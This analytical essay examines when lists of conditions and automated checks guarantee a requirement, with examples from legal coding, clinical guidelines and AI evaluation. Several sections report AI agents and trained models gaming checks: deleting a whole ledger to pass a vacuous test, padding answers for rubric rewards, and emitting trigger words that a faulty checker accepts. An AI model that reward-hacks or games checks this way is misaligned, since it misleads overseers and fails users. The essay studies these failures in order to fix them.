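**(aged 60 or over and not on an orbital mission), or (1,000 hours or more), or (500 hours or more and a licence).**

The effect of omitting an exception from a checklist depends on the exception's level. Without the exemption for 1,000 hours, the checklist is incomplete because it wrongly refuses a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence. Omitting the restriction on orbital missions makes the checklist unsound, since it would then accept for an orbital mission a 60-year-old who has never flown.

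Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 cases: 99 on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on spacecraft crews and 58 on construction insurance. They gave eight models the rules and the facts of each case, though not every model was tested on every set. The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules, which have alternative routes but no deep nesting. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and got the other seven wrong in all ten runs of a repeat test. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right.

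All seven errors in the March baseline were wrongful refusals. A new prompt telling Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently reduced these to four but produced 20 wrongful acceptances. Some of the wrongful acceptances involved people on orbital missions who had lost their age exemption.

These results did not last. By April, Opus 4.6 scored 67 out of 68 with the same prompt and model name. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance cases in March, got all 74 right on an enlarged set. Simpson and colleagues withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did much worse at a low reasoning setting, because they could not reproduce it. The tests took place in March and April 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about later models.

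The three researchers present a rule engine from the company Aethis that scored 100% throughout. But the engine ran the same formal rules that defined the right answers, so its score shows only that it applies those rules consistently. The researchers acknowledge that an engine with a badly transcribed rule would give the wrong answer every time.

### Conditions that hold singly but conflict together

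Suppose a patient has diabetes, heart failure and depression, and a doctor prescribes what the clinical guideline for each disease recommends. Every prescription passes its own check, but two of the drugs may be dangerous together.

Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, looked for such combinations in 12 guidelines from NICE, the body that writes national clinical guidelines in England. A panel of a general practitioner and two pharmacists listed the drugs that each guideline recommends for long-term use, then looked up the combinations in the standard British reference book on medicines. Drugs in the diabetes guideline had 133 potentially serious interactions with each other or with drugs in the other guidelines, compared with 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The heart failure guideline did not explicitly discuss any of its 111 interactions.

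In the reference book, "potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. Only about a fifth of the interactions in each group involved a drug that the guideline recommends for nearly everyone with the disease. NICE also expects doctors to use their judgement, so a guideline is not meant to be a complete checklist. The guidelines in the study are old, but *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* reports that most guidelines still concentrate on single diseases.

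Each guideline might be sound for patients who have only the disease it covers, but it is a mistake to extend that claim to patients with several diseases without checking the combinations. If a patient takes ten drugs, a doctor who considers each drug alone makes ten checks, but there are also 45 pairs of drugs, and three drugs can interact too. Someone has to check the whole prescription, just as the landlord has to check that each sum in a letter is next to its own date.

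Conditions that don't conflict can also fall short of the requirement when combined. ASB 018 sets one requirement for the software's accuracy and another for the values that analysts enter, such as the number of people whose DNA is in a sample. A laboratory can meet both without measuring how accurate the software is when it uses the analysts' own estimates. Jin and colleagues found that the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested the program with the true number of people, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. When New York's laboratory used estimates, its analysts put the number too low in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of these samples gave false negatives.

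### A measurable stand-in

The landlord's stand-in for clarity is a reading-age score. Letters with better scores are probably clearer on average, so the score may be a good way to compare letters, but a single exception makes a soundness claim false.

Software developers have a similar stand-in, SWE-bench Verified, which is a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. An AI model writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. Before a project adopts a patch, its maintainers have to approve it, and they look at more than test results. Even so, people often take the benchmark score as the share of real problems that a model can solve.

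METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed patches by humans, without being told which were which. Their judgement was noisy, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. METR therefore expressed the models' approval rates as a share of that 68%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been adopted.

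Some patches were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. Others were rejected because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests were too weak even to show whether the code worked.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. The 24-point gap is therefore no guide to current models. It still shows how much passing a test can differ from having the property people want, even when the test runs the actual code.

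### Checks that examine nothing

A condition that begins with "every" or "no" holds automatically when it has nothing to apply to. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A list that no letter can pass is trivially sound for a related reason, but here the cases do pass.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example in a task that asks an AI agent to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The agent's instructions forbade this, but the check did not test for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such checks in their own catalogue, all of which had passed review. A reviewer who reads such a check line by line sees only correct statements about good accounts.

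In the accounts example, both conditions are true of the empty ledger, so it is a counterexample to the soundness claim. In other cases, a condition is false or unknown, and the check reports a pass because it never tested the condition. One program in the same catalogue was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed citations to reports not on the list. An invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, passed for this reason.

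*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a failure of this sort in a release gate, an automatic check that a new version of some software must pass before release. The software looked for specified conditions in sensor readings. On one run, a database had not been set up, so every test that needed it crashed. Neither of the two tests for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds.

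Two rules produced this result:

- For false alarms, the gate collected the tests that had produced a result, counted the failures among them and passed if there were none. With no results, there were no failures.
- For consistency, it combined the results with "and" and objected only if the answer was "false". It ignored the two tests that had not run. If none had run, the answer would have been "no answer", which is not "false", so the gate would still have passed.

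The gate kept passing builds in this state for about two weeks. Jeon then made it compare the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed immediately. Jeon also recommends trying any new gate on an input where every test fails to run, because an input where everything works will never expose the fault.

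The repair ensures that the tests run, but not that they are good tests. Jeon later found that one detector triggered by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. The repaired gate would not have reported this.

Vacuous passes were common in formal verification long before AI agents. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites Beer and colleagues, who reported that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid on the first runs. In their experience, trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

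The access-control audit found the same fault in deny lists. The three language models wrote 113 clauses in all, and 12 of those clauses covered no request. One policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. A clause that never fires can't cause a wrongful denial, so it is sound, but an administrator may mistakenly believe it protects something.

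*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a way to detect vacuity in computer-checked mathematics. The project had translated a published statement about the zeros of certain functions into a formal language, and when translated back, it looked faithful to the original. But the formal version's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. The project's checker now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. A landlord could similarly run the checklist on a blank page, which should fail.

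The usual fix is to require that there is something to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the accounts check so that it looks for each of the original transactions, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. Someone still has to decide what must be present, and good work will fail if the minimum is set too high.

### Answers supplied by the party under scrutiny

Requiring that something be present does not help if the party being checked controls what the check reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check self-attested and give a short proof that it is unsound. The check applies a criterion to a value that its subject supplies. If the subject can set that value regardless of the truth, a subject that fails the requirement can choose a value that passes. One instance in their own software was a log that recorded which check had run using information from the check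 itself, so a different check could have appeared under the expected name.

It is hard to notice who controls the value. In the landlord's office, a script that compares two figures looks the same whether the second comes from the rent ledger or from the officer who wrote the letter. If it comes from the officer, and the officer has misread the ledger, both figures will be wrong but will match. The check then passes even though condition C1 is false, so the check is at fault. If the manager had instead written the condition as "the officer confirms that the balance is correct", the check would be accurate and the letter would be a counterexample. In both cases, the repair is to read the balance directly from the ledger.

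ASB 018 leaves room for the same problem. It requires test samples that represent the range of samples a laboratory intends to analyse, but the laboratory does not have to say what that range is, and none of the four did. Jin and colleagues' permissive reading required them to accept a laboratory's own conclusion that the software was fit for its purpose.

They also found signs that the developers of STRmix had carried out some of the validation. The Colorado report opens with a memo saying that the developer, ESR, had submitted the summary and data files, and it carries ESR's copyright notice. This does not prove who did the tests. But if ESR staff chose the values that an analyst would normally enter, the results are weak evidence of how well the laboratory's own analysts would do. The standard does not rule this out, because most of its requirements specify what a study must include but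 not who must do the work.

### Requirements about a whole collection

Suppose the landlord must give tenants who owe the same amount the same time to pay. Two tenants each owe £640, but one's letter gives 21 days and the other's gives 35. Both letters satisfy C2, and neither is wrong by itself, since the landlord could have given both tenants 21 days or both 35. The requirement is about how the letters compare, so the case to check is the whole batch.

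Conditions on single letters can guarantee that tenants with the same debt get the same number of days only by fixing that number in advance for each size of debt, for instance 21 days for everyone. Such a list of conditions is sound but incomplete, because a batch in which everyone gets 28 days would fail even though it treats tenants just as equally. If the list lets officers choose between deadlines for the same debt, it is unsound, because two officers can choose different deadlines and both letters can still pass.

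Fact-checking organisations have a requirement of this kind. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the profession's code of principles, which includes a commitment to nonpartisanship and fairness. An organisation that examined only one party's claims could judge every claim correctly and still break this commitment. To detect this, an editor would have to look at which claims the organisation had selected over a period, as well as reviewing individual articles.

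Confidentiality can fail in the same way. Suppose the landlord promises not to reveal what any tenant owes. One report gives the total debt for the ten flats in a building as £4,300, and another gives the total for the nine flats above the ground floor as £3,660. Neither figure alone reveals an individual debt, but subtracting one from the other shows that the ground-floor tenant owes £640. A check on the second report has to take account of the first and of anything else readers may already know. It also has to come before publication, because the landlord can't make people forget a figure they have seen.

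## Wrong checks and outputs made to pass

A false pass occurs when the conditions are too weak to guarantee the requirement, or when a check passes an output that doesn't meet its condition. Knowing how often each fault occurs lets us put an upper bound on the share of false passes. But that bound may no longer hold once people or programs start trying to produce outputs that pass.

### A bound on false passes

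Pick one of the landlord's letters at random. Let d be the probability that the letter meets every component condition but not R. Let e_i be the probability that condition i is false and check i reports a pass anyway. Then:

**probability of a false pass ≤ d + e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_n.**

To see why, take any false pass and ask whether all n conditions hold.

1. If they do, the letter is a counterexample to the soundness claim. Such letters have probability d.
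2. If they don't, some condition i is false. The letter passed every check, so it passed check i in particular. Such letters have probability e_i at most.

Every false pass falls under d or under at least one e_i, so the sum covers them all. The errors don't need to be independent, since an overlap only makes the sum larger than necessary. Evaluators often report a different error rate, which is how often the check passes a case when the condition is missing. That rate is never smaller than e_i, so the bound still holds with it in place of e_i, though less tightly.

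If there are ten checks with e_i at 1% each, and d is 3%, false passes make up at most 13% of all letters. Reducing each e_i to 0.1% lowers this limit to 4%, and perfect checks lower it to 3%. Better checks can't lower it further, because d depends only on the conditions and the requirement. An inaccurate check might stop a few counterexamples by wrongly failing a condition that holds, but perfect checks pass them all. To reduce d, the manager has to change the conditions or narrow the scope.

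These are shares of all letters written. If only half of them pass, up to 26% of the letters sent could be false passes.

The bound quickly becomes uninformative as the number of conditions grows. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often language models wrongly accept that an answer meets a criterion, treating the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini did this in 10.3% of its judgements and GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8%. A sample of 500 questions had about 26 criteria per question. Even the lower rate, added up over 26 criteria, gives a bound of about 125%, which rules nothing out. The true figure is probably much lower, because a bad answer usually fails several criteria and would have to be wrongly accepted on each.

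### How selection makes a rare gap common

The values of d and e_i depend on where the cases come from. Suppose that 9.9% of a system's ordinary outputs pass the checks and meet the requirement, while 0.1% pass without meeting it. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 pass and one of those doesn't meet the requirement, so 1% of passes are false.

If training or search makes false passes fifty times more likely relative to honest ones, there are 50 false passes for every 99 honest ones, so about a third of all passes (50/149) are false. The conditions and checks are the same as before, and a test on the old outputs would still give a false share of 1%.

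Discarding the failures alone would not do this, because the ratio would stay at 1 to 99. The ratio shifts when passing falsely is easier to learn or repeat than passing honestly. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Honest and false passes receive the same score. But on hard tasks honest attempts mostly fail, while a trick that gets past the checker may work on every task, so the trick receives more reward.

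In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a checker used to train two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code with an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", they learned to open with it but still mostly reasoned correctly, so their accuracy only levelled off too early.

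Random errors did much less harm, because a model can't learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a model of natural selection to derive that, with random errors, training moves towards correct answers as long as the checker is more likely to pass a correct answer than an incorrect one. Egashira and colleagues' experiments show that error rates measured before training do not predict the effect of errors that follow a pattern. In one test, they halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted errors on one side only. The initial error rate fell, but the trained models did worse.

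Not every rare gap grows. Phrases that were rare at the start and came mostly with bad answers became even rarer during training, although the checker accepted them. The fifty-fold increase therefore assumes a gap that the system can find and benefit from. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one study they cover, weak software tests inflated the training score by about eight points, but false passes did not multiply over 800 training steps. In another, a judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

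### Training against rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key, so developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A language model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The criteria are component conditions and the judge's verdicts are component checks, so a model can learn during training to exploit a fault in either.

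Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluated the results.

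To find the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, every 25 steps, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

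Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a point that was merely on the same topic.

To find faults in the rubrics, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once using the rubric and once without it. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

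The same three models gave both verdicts, which suggests that the rubric caused the reversal. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material. The stronger judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A smaller but nonzero loss is what one would expect if better checks reduce the e_i without changing d.

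The panel can make mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Adding more judges might not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. They also note that of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and that few of the trained models are large.

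### When one criterion makes up for another

The landlord's rule requires every condition to hold, whereas a rubric reward is a weighted sum, and a high total does not require any particular criterion to hold. Suppose the landlord had ten conditions worth a point each and sent every letter that scored at least nine. A letter that left out the amount owed could go out even if every check was accurate. The bound does not cover this false pass because the error comes from the rule for combining results. The false pass does not count towards d, since one condition is false, or towards any e_i, since the check correctly reported the failure.

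*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much the combining rule matters. It trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and reports two scores. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness measures whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, using separate criteria written by physicians and kept out of training. The same language model scores both.

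| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

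With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters. The response failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

The way points are combined explains why extra material is attractive. If three criteria are worth one point each and the points are summed, meeting the third earns a point whether or not the other two are met. If the three points are awarded only when all three criteria are met, meeting the third earns three points when the other two are met and nothing otherwise. If each of the other two is met 10% of the time, independently, the average gain from meeting the third is only 0.03 points.

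This incentive was visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edits the original model's answers to 300 cases and scores them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward.

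Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall score did at least as well, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group, so this result does not show that "all must hold" is the best rule for training. The scores for each question's two to five groups were still added up, and every trained version in the table stayed well below the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the same kind of reversal to missing criteria, which may still account for most of the loss here.

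A full conjunction can also give a model little to learn from in training, because all the answers being compared can receive identical rewards. This happens in about two thirds of the sets of answers when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merges all the groups into one. A developer can avoid this by training on partial credit and still accepting an output only if every condition holds.

Some scoring rules compromise between a sum and a full conjunction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise adds up the rest. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the dependencies among criteria as a graph, so an answer gets no credit for a point whose prerequisite is missing. Adjusting the weights is less reliable. As *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points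 out, criteria with equal weights can still contribute unequally, because a judge may separate "met" from "not met" by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another.

Training on a weighted sum can also improve outputs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it improved appropriateness in creative and other writing by 16 points, for reasons that remain unclear. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 900 tasks with expert-written rubrics and rewarded it for the fraction of criteria it met. That fraction rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on new tasks. Scores also rose on two benchmarks built by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, the company that produced the rubrics, and report a single training run, but the gains on outside benchmarks make it unlikely that the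 model had merely learned to get high scores from the judge. Their tasks consist of many explicit instructions, so meeting more criteria may match what the user wants more closely than it does in medical advice.

Meeting a high fraction of the criteria is a much weaker result than meeting all of them, because small failure rates build up over many criteria. On Mehta and colleagues' benchmark, the best model in June 2026 met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks.

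### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

If rubrics mostly reward additions, a natural repair is to penalise material that is wrong or unnecessary. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did this with a reward called FORK. It splits an answer into sentences and defines precision as the share that are both factually correct and needed for some criterion. It then combines precision P with rubric coverage V, in the simplest version as a harmonic mean:

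**reward = 2PV / (P + V).**

An answer with precision 0.9 and coverage 0.1 would get 0.5 from an ordinary average but only 0.18 from this formula, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other.

Ryu and colleagues used the same small model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. After training on coverage alone, the model's answers were nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred them to the original model's on only 3.1% of questions. After training with FORK, it preferred the trained model's answers on 68.0%. Compared with training on coverage alone, FORK raised precision from 25.5% to 53.2% and lowered coverage slightly, from 35.7% to 32.5%. When an ordinary average replaced the harmonic mean, coverage fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for low coverage with high precision.

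How the criteria are combined seems to matter more than which ones are included. Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two criteria to the weighted sum, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. The model won only 4.3% of comparisons. It won 44.0% when a judge assessed the same two properties sentence by sentence and the harmonic mean combined the result with coverage. The two versions also measure precision differently, so the harmonic mean may not account for all of the improvement.

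The exact win rates depend heavily on the judge's prompt. One variant that had won 20.7% of comparisons won 88.6% with a different prompt. FORK did well under both prompts, but its precision score still relies on a language model to judge which sentences are necessary, a new weakness that a model could learn to exploit in training.

### Fixing the conditions before seeing the candidate

Another remedy is to write the conditions before seeing the output to be checked. A manager who has just read an officer's letter may write conditions that the letter happens to meet, and may overlook the second balance because the letter's main paragraph seems clear.

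In experiments with FORK, Ryu and colleagues compared a version that used precision criteria written before training with one that used new criteria at each step, written after a judge had read the model's current answer. The fixed criteria won 20.7% of comparisons and the changing ones 14.3%. The fixed criteria also did better on a second benchmark and under the other judge prompt. But the judge had written them after comparing the original model with one already trained on coverage, so it had already seen which faults were likely. Their advantage may therefore not have come from being written without sight of the current answer.

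Sun and colleagues apply the remedy more strictly in their system for checking AI agents, which repairs its lists of conditions when a second model attacks them. The model that writes the conditions for accepting a finished task sees the task description and some information about the starting state, but not the agent's answer, files or record of work. The agent therefore can't persuade it to narrow the goal, for example to "the provided tests pass".

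Sun and colleagues tested their system on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks, some attempts passed the benchmark and others failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method that used the same underlying model to score transcripts. Their system also runs programs and inspects files, so the comparison does not show how much fixing the conditions contributed.

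One case shows the value of taking conditions from the task itself. The task was to write a fast program for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The description gave an equation that the output had to satisfy. The benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and it passed one agent's incorrect program. Sun and colleagues' system used the equation as a condition, tried 4,083 arrays and found a matrix for which the program's output violated the equation.

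Fixing the conditions does not guarantee that the checks use independent evidence. In two of the six tasks that the system got wrong, it checked a failed attempt against the agent's own output and approved it. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the check relied on the agent's repaired copy. In two other tasks, the system could not run the decisive checks. The fixed list of conditions may also omit a requirement, which leaves d as large as before.

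The remedy does not stop selection either. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both used rubrics written before training began, and the models still learned to score well with worse answers. This could happen without the models influencing the criteria, because training rewarded any answer that met them. The same risk exists when Sun and colleagues' system sends failed checks back to an agent that is still working. In their trials, this feedback raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87. Tasks counted as solved if they passed the benchmark's own tests, so the gain did not come merely from satisfying the system that gave the feedback.

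In the other two of the six tasks, the system read the description too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. A stronger model corrected some of the system's other errors but not all of this kind. Both models rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported "sys", a standard Python module, when the task had named only three others.

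## Requirements that can be read in more than one way

Everyone could see that the video-processing program imported "sys", but they disagreed about whether the task's list of three modules ruled out all others. More accurate checks can't resolve that kind of disagreement. A soundness claim requires R to have a settled meaning, and words such as "clear", "reasonable" or "misleading" may not give it one.

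### Open texture

Some words are vague. No exact number of days makes notice "reasonable", but a manager can fix this by picking a number, such as the 14 days in C2. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem, which he called open texture, in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". Chemists can define gold well enough to classify every sample they have met. But a substance might turn up that passes all their tests for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation, and the definition would not settle whether it was gold. Stricter rules can remove vagueness, but open texture remains because nobody can anticipate every case.

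The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His 1958 example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the penumbra. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Lawmakers who wanted a quiet park may never have considered whether to give up some quiet for children with electric toy cars, so someone has to decide that when the first case arises.

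Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 that even in core cases, how a rule applies depends on its purpose. He imagined a group that wants to mount a working army truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. A truck is certainly a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. If Fuller is right, a checklist can go wrong even in the cases its author thought were easiest.

"Clear" has an open texture too. Suppose the landlord starts printing a code on each letter that tenants can scan with a phone to see their current balance, and the balance changes after a tenant reads the letter but before they pay. The manager who wrote R never considered this case, so the wording of R doesn't determine whether what the tenant owes is clear.

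### Three claims of different strength

The proof from assumptions A1 to A6 took a letter to be clear if its tenant could tell which sum to pay and by when. That is only one reading of R. Here are three that a competent person could defend from the rule's wording and purpose, which makes them admissible:

- **Ordinary reader:** a typical adult who reads English could tell from the letter which sum to pay and by when.
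- **This tenant:** the person who receives the letter can tell.
- **Breakdown:** a typical adult could also tell how the sum arose.

A manager who announces that the checklist is sound might mean any of these:

| Claim | In full |
|---|---|
| Sound on a stated reading | Every letter in scope that meets all the conditions meets R on one reading, which the manager has written down |
| Sound on every admissible reading | Every such letter meets R on all the admissible readings |
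| Sound on the later reading | Every such letter meets R on the reading that an authority, such as a court, will adopt |

Soundness on every admissible reading is the strongest claim. It entails soundness on the stated reading if that reading is admissible, and soundness on the later reading if the authority chooses an admissible one. The two weaker claims do not entail each other. If the court's reading is stricter than the manager's, a letter can meet the stated reading and still lose in court. If the court's reading is more lenient, every letter that meets the stated reading also meets the court's, so a decomposition that is sound on the stated reading is sound on the court's too, even though the manager guessed wrong.

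Suppose the manager has repaired the list so that a letter can contain only one balance and one deadline, and an officer writes: "You owe £640. Please pay it by 30 April." A typical adult can follow this, and the repaired list may well be sound on the ordinary-reader reading. But a tenant with dementia might not, so the list is not sound on the this-tenant reading unless the scope excludes such tenants. The letter is also a counterexample on the breakdown reading. The list is therefore not sound on all admissible readings.

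To make it so, the manager would have to require a breakdown and have someone confirm that each tenant had understood. Many letters that are clear to a typical adult would then fail. A breakdown could also violate the ban on a second balance. More fundamentally, the manager would need a complete list of admissible readings, and open texture is a reason to doubt that anyone can write one.

A claim that the checklist is sound on the later reading is a forecast. If a judge decides next year that arrears letters must show how the debt arose, the forecast was wrong, even if the manager described the list and the letters accurately. Past decisions can support the forecast but can't prove it. A professional who signs for the checklist has to choose which reading the signature covers.

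### What happens when people code the same rule separately

A speed limit looks much easier than "clear". Speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's reasons don't matter. According to a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, a program should only have to compare two speeds. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", later a chapter in the book *Robot Law*.

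Researchers asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They all worked from the same record of a commuter's speed and the same table of speed limits. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

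The programs' output ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers all had the same data, so errors in the data can't explain the difference. They had to decide whether to tolerate a small excess, as police officers usually do, and whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many. Suppose a car records its speed every second and stays 3 mph over the limit for a minute. Depending on those two decisions, the driver gets no ticket, one ticket or 60.

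Part of the spread must come from the different instructions, so people with the same instructions disagree less than the spread suggests. Still, the words "speed limit" were not enough to determine how many offences a drive contained. Shay and colleagues recommended that the responsible authority have a specification drafted and tested, so the authority would in effect choose the reading before anyone wrote the code.

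Later studies had people code real statutes. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 teams coded an extract from US bankruptcy law about debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Courts agree that each type of debt needs separate consideration, but only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three. Five of the six teams that included a law student got the structure wrong. The participants were mostly students with less than five hours for the task, so experienced firms may do better.

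The "undue hardship" exception for student loans has more than one reading. Most federal appeals courts use the Brunner standard, under which debtors must prove three things, including that repayment would deny them a "minimal" standard of living. Two courts weigh all the circumstances instead, which is more lenient. None of the nine teams without a law student noticed the ambiguity, and six of them just asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship. The six teams with a law student all noticed it, but five made the test stricter so that they could code it. Many of the law students replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line.

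A strict reading makes "you qualify" safer advice but "you don't qualify" riskier. Three of the teams with a law student coded only the Brunner standard, so their tools could discourage a debtor who lives where the lenient standard applies. Here too, one of the three claims can be true while another is false, since such a tool might be sound on the Brunner reading and still give wrong advice in the two lenient regions. Precedent binds the lower courts in each region, so a developer who knows where the debtor lives can predict which standard a judge will use, though not how the judge will apply it.

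Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, studied three legally trained coders working separately on the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, their code was 4.27% similar on average. The coders then met for two hours to agree on key terms, and in the second week similarity rose to 57.64%. They coded different sections each week, so the meeting may not account for the whole rise. Some of the initial difference may also have been in names rather than meaning. Even after the meeting, the coders made interpretive choices that needed legal evaluation, which Witt and colleagues treat as a separate task from making the code consistent.

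### What a proof about a formal version proves

A computer can check a proof only if its premises and conclusion are in a formal language. The landlord would therefore have to replace R with a formal version, R′. The machine-checked result would be:

**for every x in scope, if C1(x) and ... and Cn(x), then R′(x).**

To reach the original soundness claim, one more premise is needed:

**for every x in scope, if R′(x), then R(x).**

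The proof does not establish this premise. Suppose R′ is "the letter states the ledger balance and gives a calendar date at least 14 days ahead". R′ joins C1 and C2, so the proof takes one line and will pass any computer check. The letter with two balances meets R′ but is still not clear.

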